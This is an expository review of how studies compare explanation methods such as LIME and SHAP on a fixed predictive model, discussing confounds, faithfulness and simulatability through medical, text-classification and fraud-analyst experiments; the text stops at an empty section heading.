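# Comparing explanation methods on a fixed predictive model: how the studies are designed and what they can show

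## Predictive models, explainers and the reasons for holding the model fixed

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Its main products are explainers, which are algorithms that take a predictive model, usually with one input, and return an account of what the model did with that input. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 300 papers that proposed new explainers. One in seven of those papers included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. A bank or hospital that wants an explainer therefore has little evidence for choosing one over another.

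In an explainer-focused study, researchers keep the predictive model the same, swap the explainer, and measure whether people do better with one explainer's output than with another's, or whether one explainer describes the model more accurately.

### A loan decision and its explanation

A bank might use a predictive model, trained on past loans, to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. For one applicant, the model returns 32%. An explainer shows how the estimate departs from the 20% for the average applicant. Two missed payments add 15 points, a short employment history adds 6, and a high income subtracts 9. A loan officer, the reader, sees the estimate and the explanation, then performs a task. The task might be to approve or decline the loan, or to guess what the model would return for a different applicant. The study compares scores on this task. Explainer-focused studies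 that test readers have these four parts (model, explainer, reader, task), and in some recent ones the reader is an AI agent.

The list in this example is a feature attribution: it gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that many attribution methods share one form. Each of them replaces the complicated model, near a single input, with a sum:

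g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if absent, φᵢ is the credit feature i receives, and φ₀ is the starting value before any feature is known. For the loan applicant, φ₀ is 20 and the three credits are +15, +6 and −9.

Two methods of this form come up often. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of an input by removing features at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

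Lundberg and Lee's SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, each changes the model's expected output by an amount that depends on the order. SHAP credits each feature with its average change over all possible orders, and the credits add up exactly to the model's output.

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, describes both methods as the dominant model-agnostic ones in practice.

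Methods that share this form can still assign different credits. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of credits, the Shapley values, satisfies all three of these conditions: the credits sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. LIME with its usual settings does not satisfy all three. The proof is a mathematical argument for SHAP, not evidence that a loan officer will make better decisions with it.

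Rawal and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty by running four explainers on one patient whom a neural network had classed as diabetic. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input, counted it as evidence for diabetes. Each result may well be correct under its own method's definition of "contribution", so choosing between them requires a test that doesn't depend on either definition.

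### Judging models and judging explainers

In most practical uses, explanations help people judge the model. In *Explainability in Focus*, a seminar report on how to evaluate explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) describe an auditor who reads explanations to check whether a system meets some requirement, such as that protected attributes have no undue influence on its decisions.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early demonstration with two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by relying on words like "Posting" from the message headers. The second, trained on a cleaned version of the data, reached 88.6%. On web pages the researchers collected separately, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. Crowd workers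 with no machine-learning training mostly picked the better one when they saw explanations from both classifiers side by side.

There, the researchers used the explainer to examine the classifiers, but in the same experiment they also compared two explainers. They produced some explanations with LIME and others with a simpler "greedy" procedure, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and had 100 workers judge each version. Because the two classifiers never changed, the workers' higher success rate with LIME counts as evidence about LIME.

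Studies that use explanations to test a model assume that the explainer is accurate, while studies that test explainers take the model as given. An auditor who concludes from SHAP values that a loan model ignores ethnicity assumes that those values describe the model correctly. If loan officers reject a model after seeing an explanation of it, their reaction alone doesn't show whether the model is bad or the explainer has misdescribed it.

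### The quantity that these studies estimate

Call the model f and the two explainers A and B. Let Y(A, f) be the score that a particular reader would get on a particular input with A's explanation of f, and Y(B, f) the score that the same reader would get on the same input with B's. The explainer contrast is then

Δ(A, B; f) = mean over inputs and readers of [ Y(A, f) − Y(B, f) ]

Both terms of the difference use the same model f. A reader who has already seen a case can't judge it afresh, so researchers can't observe both scores for one reader and one input. Instead, they randomly assign readers or cases to experimental conditions, called arms, such as "model output plus LIME explanation", and compare the average scores.

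Under this definition, the result also depends on which inputs and readers a study uses. A sample with many model errors can produce a different contrast from a sample of ordinary applications, and experienced officers may gain from an explainer that confuses trainees. Some studies have no readers. Rawal and colleagues, for example, define the same contrast using a quality score that a computer calculates from the input, the model and the explanation, and they average the score over the dataset.

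Uplift instead compares an explainer with an otherwise identical arm without the explanation, where readers see the application and the 32% but no list. If Y(none, f) is the outcome in that arm, the uplift of A is the mean of Y(A, f) − Y(none, f). The contrast between A and B equals the uplift of A minus the uplift of B, because the Y(none, f) terms cancel.

Because of this cancellation, a study that reports only which explainer did better doesn't show whether either one is better than no explainer. If officers make the right call on 74% of applications with the model's output alone, 71% with explainer A and 66% with explainer B, then A beats B by five points, but the bank would do best to use neither. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, reports a similar result for professional fraud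 analysts, whose errors cost 9.7% of possible revenue with a version of SHAP, 11.6% with LIME and 8.9% with the model's score alone. The experiment found no evidence that the explanations helped.

### What goes wrong when the model changes too

Suppose one company tests explainer A with a model that is right 90% of the time, and another company tests explainer B with a model that is right 70% of the time. In both trials the readers ignore the explanations and follow the model, so the first group gets 90% of cases right and the second gets 70%. Explainer A appears to be 20 points better, though neither explainer affected the results.

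Splitting the difference in two shows where the 20 points come from:

Y(A, f₉₀) − Y(B, f₇₀) = [ Y(A, f₉₀) − Y(B, f₉₀) ] + [ Y(B, f₉₀) − Y(B, f₇₀) ]

The first bracket, the explainer contrast, is zero in this example. The second, the effect of having a better model, accounts for all 20 points. Accuracy is a confound here, meaning a difference between the arms, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. When both arms use the same model, the second bracket is always zero.

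This matters even if readers don't always follow the model. Suppose they follow it on a share p of cases, chosen roughly at random, and otherwise use their own judgement, which is right 65% of the time with either model. The spurious gap is then 20p points, or 10 points for readers who follow the model half the time. A gap like that can easily hide a real effect in the other direction. If explainer B had helped its readers catch some of the weaker model's mistakes and raised their accuracy from 70% to 78%, it would still have looked 12 points worse than an explainer that did nothing but was paired with the stronger model.

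Sokol and Vogt (2024) write in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that the quality of the explained model can skew the evaluation of an explainer. They list this problem among the common deficiencies of the field and say that researchers rarely acknowledge it.

Matching the two models on accuracy would remove only part of the problem. If the task is to guess the model's output, a model that approves 95% of applicants is easy to guess with any explainer. Two equally accurate models can also make different errors, and officers may be able to catch one model's errors but not the other's. The safe course is to use one trained model, the same inputs, and the same displayed output in every arm.

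Even when the model is fixed, something besides the explainer may vary. Sokol and Vogt separate the algorithm that extracts information from a model from the display that presents it. If explainer A's numbers appear in a coloured bar chart and B's in a table, the comparison also includes the effect of the display. Fixing the model also means that the result is established only for that model. A may do better than B on one bank's model but worse on another's, and a study of a single model cannot show whether this happens.

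### An operating-theatre study without a score-only arm

A well-known medical experiment shows how easily a model and its explainer end up bundled together. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) built Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous drop in blood oxygen, in patients under general anaesthesia. Their paper, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. They developed the system's model, which combines many small decision trees, on records of 53,126 procedures from two hospitals.

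Prescience displays a risk and the Shapley-value contributions behind it. In one example, the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the typical odds. The display breaks this down into factors of 1.9 for high body mass index, 1.4 for low tidal volume (the amount of gas per breath), 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. The factors multiply because the system adds the contributions on a logarithmic scale.

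Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded surgeries and estimated the patient's risk of hypoxaemia, at the start of surgery in 198 cases and at 523 moments during surgery. The researchers split the cases into two sets and the doctors into two groups. Three doctors had help from Prescience on the first set only and two had it on the second set only, so no doctor judged the same case both with and without help. The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ends in hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen one that does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1.

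| Who made the estimate | Start of surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Doctors with risk score and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with the system than without it. But they saw either both the score and the explanation or neither, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations contributed to the improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism. The experiment needed another arm in which doctors saw the same screen with the score of 2.4 but without the factors.

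The last row of the table makes the omission more serious. A doctor who copied the displayed risk every time would have matched Prescience, at 0.83 and 0.81, and beaten the average of the doctors who had its help. Access to the number was therefore enough to produce more than the whole gain. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when doctors moved their estimates away from the system's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have helped the doctors decide when to accept the number, had no effect, or given them reasons to override it when they should not have, and the data fit all three possibilities.

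The design tests reasonably well whether the whole system helps in replayed surgeries, but it does not show whether the explanations deserve the credit. The university's announcement of the published study, the Allen School's *"Prescience" interpretable machine-learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), calls Prescience a marked improvement over "uninterpretable machine learning solutions". No doctor in the experiment worked with an uninterpretable system, so the experiment does not support that comparison. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP has since become the dominant explainer in this branch of medicine and that the field still has no standardised way of evaluating explanations.

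### Models that serve as their own explanation

Some models, which researchers call inherently interpretable, need no separate explainer. Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For example, a bank could give applicants two points for steady employment, subtract three for each missed payment, and approve anyone above a threshold.

Models that serve as their own explanations fit badly into a fixed-model design. Suppose the bank wants to know whether officers understand a scorecard better than a small decision tree. These are two different models and will give different predictions for some applicants. Changing the explanation therefore changes the model, so both bracketed terms of the earlier equation are present again, and no choice of study arms can separate them. A prototype model, which classifies an input by its resemblance to stored examples,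 raises the same difficulty. Hase and Bansal (2020) included one among the five methods they compared in tests with human readers in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) hoped for an evaluation that would depend only on the quality of the explanation. It would not matter whether the explanation was the model itself or a later interpretation of a black box, or whether the prediction was correct. It is hard to see how an experiment could fully achieve this for inherently interpretable models.

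Researchers can still make narrower comparisons that hold the model fixed. They can keep the scorecard and vary how they present it. Sokol and Vogt argue that such models need only this kind of testing, because their explanations are accurate by construction. They also argue that the testing is worth doing, citing evidence that pictures of decision trees mislead people into treating the first question in the tree as the most important one. Researchers can also run LIME or SHAP on the scorecard and compare the result with showing officers the card itself. Neither design answers the bank's original question, which was about two models. A comparison between the scorecard and the tree should be reported as a comparison of two complete systems.

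### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

So far Y has been an unspecified score, but the choice of score can reverse the ranking of two explainers. Three properties of explanations are easy to confuse.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound human, but nothing ensures that they describe how the model that made the decision works. The same paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst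 case when legal consequences depend on it.

Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and an explainer can be scored by how much it improves those predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the person is given an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person is also given the output and says how the input would have to change for the model to return a different output.

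An explanation that scores well on one property may score poorly on another. A complete printout of a thousand decision trees would be perfectly faithful to the model but useless to a person trying to predict its output. Hase and Bansal also asked their participants to rate the explanations, and the ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped.

Faithfulness and plausibility differ most when the model is bad. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode. Explainer A correctly puts postcode at the top of its list, while explainer B wrongly lists missed payments and low income. Officers who rate the two explanations for good sense will probably prefer B, because its list matches how they think about loans. Sokol and Vogt note that an explanation can be correct about the model and still look flawed to its reader, either because the model has learned a spurious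 pattern or because the reader is mistaken about the world. Holding the model fixed does not prevent this, because the less faithful explainer can still be rated higher when both explain the same bad model.

The verdict on an explanation method can depend on what a study measures. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations looked harmful if judged by trust in the model, but very successful if judged by knowledge of how it worked. The researchers deliberately trained a poor image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations that highlighted the parts of each image behind the prediction. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from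 10 to 3 after they saw the explanations, while the number who mentioned snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

The remedy is to ask readers about the model rather than about the world. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, the right answer is whatever the model returns, even if the model is wrong. Automated scores should also test explanations against the model. Rawal and colleagues complain that researchers working with images often count an explanation as good if it picks out the "correct" region, such as the animal, regardless of whether the model used that region. By that standard, an explanation that highlighted the husky would have scored higher than the one that highlighted the snow, even though the model relied on the snow.

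### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use, and later authors have largely kept their scheme.

Functionally grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a computed proxy for quality, such as how short an explanation is or how well it tracks the model's behaviour. This is inexpensive, and researchers can repeat it on many models. Its weakness is that the proxy may not reflect quality, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it should first be validated in experiments with people. Some researchers have also tried to use a model in place of the human reader. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes training a second model to predict the first one's outputs with the help of its explanations. The second model's success serves as an estimate of how useful the explanations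 would be to humans, based on earlier findings that such scores correlate with human judgements of usefulness. Sokol and Vogt are sceptical of a related idea, replacing participants in user studies with language models, because so much depends on the setting in which people use an explanation.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Members of the public might guess the loan model's output for invented applicants, or choose the better of two explanations. Participants are easy to find, and in a guessing task the experimenter always knows the right answer, because it is the model's output.

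Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people who would use them, doing their real work, such as loan officers deciding applications or doctors assessing patients. As an extra benchmark, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task. These studies are expensive and often small, and the right answer can be impossible to know. In lending, for example, Stumpf and colleagues point out that nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

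Researchers disagree about how far results from the less realistic levels carry over to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw the three levels as informing one another, with researchers using field studies to decide which simplified tasks are worth running, and simplified tasks to decide which automated scores to trust. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that performance in simplified settings does not generalise to real use. A realistic study can still lack good controls. The anaesthesiology study had practising doctors and real surgical records, which puts it close to the most realistic level, but it could not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the risk score.

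## A test of whether people can predict a classifier from its explanations

Hase and Bansal published an early design meant to include the control that the anaesthesiology study lacks, using a much simpler task. People guess what a classifier will output, first without explanations and then with them. Several later studies copy or modify this procedure.

### The forward and counterfactual tests

Hase and Bansal trained two neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right on 80.9% of test excerpts. The other used personal records (tabular data) to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83.5% of the time. In each test, a participant worked with one dataset and one explanation method.

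The forward test has four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction.
2. Without looking back at the examples, the participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without explanations of those inputs.

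The change in accuracy between phases 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations.

In the counterfactual test, which has no study phase, the participant sees an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predicts the model's output for the edited version. In a second round, the participant answers the same questions but is also shown an explanation of the model's output on the original input.

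For example, the model rated this review positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. LIME's explanation attributed the rating mostly to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive. Three of six responses were correct before participants saw explanations from LIME or the Prototype method, and five of six were correct afterwards.

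Other explanations did not help readers predict the classifier's output after an edit. Anchor, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule, attributed another positive rating to the word "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied.

### What the four controls rule out

An explanation can reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. In the loan example, a reader can add up the listed points and get the model's estimate without understanding anything about the model. LIME's display in this experiment even included the predicted output. Hase and Bansal therefore never asked participants to predict the output for an input whose explanation they could see. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same items they saw explained, and some researchers still do this. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors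 with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) asked people to guess a classifier's output for sentences whose words were coloured according to the explanation.

People also learn from examples without explanations. Someone who reads 16 reviews next to the model's predictions may notice that it misclassifies sarcastic reviews. The participants' first round of predictions measures what they know at that point, so that researchers don't attribute this knowledge to the explanations.

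The third control deals with participants who give the true label instead of predicting the model's output. If a model is right on 81% of reviews, someone who judges every review correctly will match it 81% of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, so this strategy would score only 50%. In their counterfactual test, half of the edits left the model's output unchanged. Böck and colleagues used five sentences, all of which the model had classified correctly, so a participant who gave the right labels would have got a perfect score. In the prediction test of *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), the models were right on 80 to 90% of the chosen samples, so giving the true labels would have scored 80 to 90%.

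Balancing the inputs doesn't help when readers make the same mistakes as the classifier. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which used language models in place of human readers. Some of the language models matched a classifier on more than 70% of balanced items without any examples or explanations. Human readers probably share some of a classifier's mistakes too, but they would do so in both rounds, so most of the effect should cancel out when measuring the change in score between rounds.

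The last control is to require an answer for every input. Suppose an explainer produces the rule "if the review contains 'masterpiece', the output is positive", and the word occurs in five reviews out of a hundred. Participants who may skip questions could answer only those five and get them all right, which would make the explainer look excellent. When they must answer all hundred, their score also reflects the 95 reviews the rule doesn't cover.

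### Results for five methods

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three, two for low scores on a screening test and one for working implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with a new dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

The students tested LIME, Anchor, the Prototype method and two others. Decision Boundary changes an input step by step until the prediction flips, and Composite combines the other four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

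| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

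Only two of the twenty intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = .032). The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. The other eighteen results don't show that the explanations were useless, because most of the intervals are wide enough to include a gain of ten points.

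The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". With text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Composite was among the best-rated methods in both domains, but its explanations raised the students' accuracy on tabular data by only a third of a percentage point.

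### Correcting for ten comparisons

Five methods and two kinds of data make ten comparisons, and LIME's p = .014 is the smallest of the ten. If no method had any effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this small would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰ ≈ 0.13

The standard Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives 10 × .014 = .14. Either way, the result no longer meets the conventional .05 threshold. The same correction raises the p-value for the Prototype result, which comes from a second set of ten comparisons, from .032 to .32. Hase and Bansal report the uncorrected values but advise caution because the intervals are wide.

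LIME may still help with tabular data. The correction doesn't change the best estimate of 11 points, but it makes chance a more plausible explanation than the p-value of .014 suggests. The result also comes from 179 responses by a handful of students, because the researchers aimed for at least three complete tests per condition and assigned the remaining participants to Composite. With so few people, the study can't show much about how readers differ, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval implies.

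Choosing between explainers requires comparing two methods, and the difference between them is even less certain than the estimate for either one. On tabular data, the gap between LIME and Composite, the best and worst of the five, is 10.9 points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 13.6 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any explainer is better than another.

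### The Prototype method changed the model

LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary can explain any classifier, whereas the Prototype method is itself a classifier. Hase and Bansal built it by giving the original network a new final layer and training the result. In their appendix, they report that its accuracy was 80.64% on text and 81.90% on tabular data, compared with 80.93% and 83.49% for the original network.

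Two text classifiers with these similar accuracies could still disagree on as many as 38% of inputs if they never made the same mistake. The real figure is probably much lower, because the Prototype model started from the original network's weights.

Hase and Bansal don't say whether participants in the Prototype condition had to predict the Prototype model's outputs or the original network's. If it was the Prototype model's, the gain of 9.53 points was measured on a different model from LIME's results, so the two aren't comparable. In that case, the test items may not have been properly balanced either, since everyone working on a dataset received the same items and the two models can err on different ones. If it was the original network's, participants were predicting its outputs from explanations of another model.

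The researchers took more care over this in the Composite condition, where they kept the layers that process the input identical to the original network's so that the stored examples would reflect the model they wanted to explain. They did not discuss the change of model as a possible confound when comparing the methods.

### Whether practice could produce the gains

By the second round of the forward test, participants have read the 16 examples twice and are answering the same questions again, so they might improve even without explanations. No group repeated the test without explanations to measure this. Hase and Bansal therefore go too far when they attribute any improvement in the second round only to the explanations.

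*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) uses the same four phases and acknowledges that the change in accuracy also reflects growing familiarity with the material. It argues that the comparison between methods is still fair. If practice adds the same amount for every method, it cancels out of the difference between two methods, as does the score without explanations. The fixed order is therefore a bigger problem for claims that an explainer helps at all than for claims that one explainer beats another.

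In the forward test, the five changes in the table average almost zero, so practice probably added little unless the explanations hurt performance enough to cancel it out. In the counterfactual test, all five methods show gains, averaging about six points. The explanations may all have helped, or people may do better on a second attempt regardless. The lower end of the Prototype interval is 0.98 points, so a practice effect of one point would make that result indistinguishable from zero.

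### Editing reviews to change the model's output

A separate group that never sees explanations would remove this problem. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used such groups in a study of 173 crowd workers. Its models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, so participants had little to gain from guessing the true label.

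Participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience described. They saw the model's new output after each edit. During training, most groups also saw highlighted words that an explainer had picked out. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews. Arora and colleagues mixed training and testing this way because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they learned from the examples.

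The main model was BERT, a language model adapted to the task. LIME and Integrated Gradients produced local explanations, which concern one review at a time. For a global explanation, the researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other reviews. It agreed with BERT 88.2% of the time. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights, and another also saw the linear model's 20 strongest words for each class.

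| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of BERT's output | Test reviews whose classification participants flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Imitation model, highlights only | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Imitation model, highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses, but the group with the word lists flipped 18.7 percentage points more of the test reviews than the control group (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). With highlights alone, the gain was 7.3 points and the interval just included zero. The difference may have appeared only in the editing task because guessing an output requires a person to weigh every cue in a review, while a successful edit may need only one or two cues that the person knows to be effective.

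Participants who saw LIME's highlights made 67% of their first word substitutions on the top fifth of highlighted words, so inattention does not explain LIME's poor result. These edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits guided by Integrated Gradients or the imitation model. Integrated Gradients helped people flip BERT's classification of reviews only while the highlights were visible.

The most successful group received a list of 40 words that apply to every review, while the LIME group received no such list, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation models explain better in general. A fair comparison of the two algorithms would give both groups a list of the same length. Researchers could compile the LIME list by combining LIME's results over many reviews.

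### What later simulation studies found

Later experiments have not confirmed LIME's gain. Schoenegger and colleagues tested 36 people on classifiers that detect machine-written text. After seeing LIME explanations, participants' accuracy at predicting the detectors fell from 74.1% to 64.4% (p = .006), which remains significant after correction for the three methods tested. Practice can't easily explain the fall, since it would normally raise accuracy. SHAP and Anchor made no significant difference, yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) found LIME and SHAP equally helpful at first for predicting a house-price classifier, but LIME helped more once participants also saw explanations of misclassified and counterfactual cases. Which of the two helps more seems to depend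 on the task and on which examples people study.

Harmful explanations also appear in work on images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes prediction tests with 1,150 people, reports that participants were worse at predicting a classifier when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied the counterfactual test to explanations that the language model GPT-4 wrote for its own answers. Twenty-eight people saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth present the gain in accuracy as evidence that self-explanations help, but two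 points is very little in a study where the explanations always came second. The change in accuracy also ranged from −2 to +6 points across the seven methods used to construct the related questions.

When explanations fail to help, they may be inaccurate, or readers may be unable to use them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. A heatmap marked the stretch. Because it didn't show whether the stretch contained a peak or a valley, the researchers could include it on the test items without giving away the answer. Four groups saw heatmaps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% and 55% of the correct stretch, respectively.

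The groups predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the outputs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% coverage was inconclusive, while at 70% and below hardly anyone did much better than chance. Inaccurate explanations can therefore account for some failures. But many participants stayed near chance even with fully correct heatmaps, so a faithful explainer can also fail because its readers don't know how to use the output. Participants' ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations, so developers who don't yet know whether their explainer is accurate have little reason to rely on user ratings.

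## Two studies of fraud analysts using the same model

Two linked experiments tested whether explanations help an analyst at an online shop decide whether an order is fraudulent. Analysts make this decision as part of their job, whereas people rarely have to guess a model's output at work. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) reported the original experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?*, and Amarasinghe and colleagues published the follow-up in 2024. Four researchers worked on both.

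The experiments used the same merchant, fraud model, three professional analysts and three explainers. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The merchant was already using it to score orders from 0 to 1000. Its system approved most orders below 500 automatically and declined most above 617. Analysts reviewed the orders in between, where the model was least certain, so the results cover only hard cases.

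The three explainers were LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. TreeInterpreter traces an order's path down each tree and, at each split, credits the change in the estimate to the feature the tree splits on.

### The original experiment

Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts information in three stages. For 200 orders, the analysts saw only the order's details, such as the shipping address and payment history. For another 200, they also saw the model's score. In the last stage, which had 300 orders per explainer, they also saw an explanation. Comparing the last two stages isolates the effect of the explanation, which was not possible in the anaesthesiology study.

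All three explainers used the same display. It listed the six features with the largest contributions in plain language, in red if they raised the fraud score and in green if they lowered it. Sokol and Vogt warn that layout can cause differences between explainers, but the shared display rules this out for LIME and TreeSHAP. It also limits the finding, because a list of six of the 111 available features may leave out much of what produced the score, especially if an explainer spreads the contributions across many features.

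The lists did differ in content. For the same order, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features, LIME and TreeSHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%, or between one and two features out of six. LIME's lists were also repetitive, with its most common feature appearing in about 90% of them.

Half of the sampled orders were fraudulent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Mean time |
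|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

Seeing the score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 points, to about the level of guessing (p = .08, significant at the 10% level both studies used). They were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but less accurate than with only the order details.

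### Conflicting accounts of the original result

Jesus and colleagues state in both their results table and their text that no explainer differed significantly from the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues, however, write that the original researchers attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explainers. This description may come from the original abstract, which says that all the explainers improved accuracy over the score but doesn't mention significance.

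The gains ranged from 5.5 to 8.7 points, but Jesus and colleagues had chosen their sample sizes to detect differences of 15 points. If the decisions are independent, TreeSHAP's gain of 8.7 points has a 95% interval from about 0 to 18. Pooling the three explainer arms gives a gain of about 7 points with a p-value of roughly .07, which would pass the 10% threshold, but neither paper reports such a test. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations undid some of the harm from showing the score. It gives no reason to think analysts did better with the score and an explanation than with neither.

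### Changes in the follow-up

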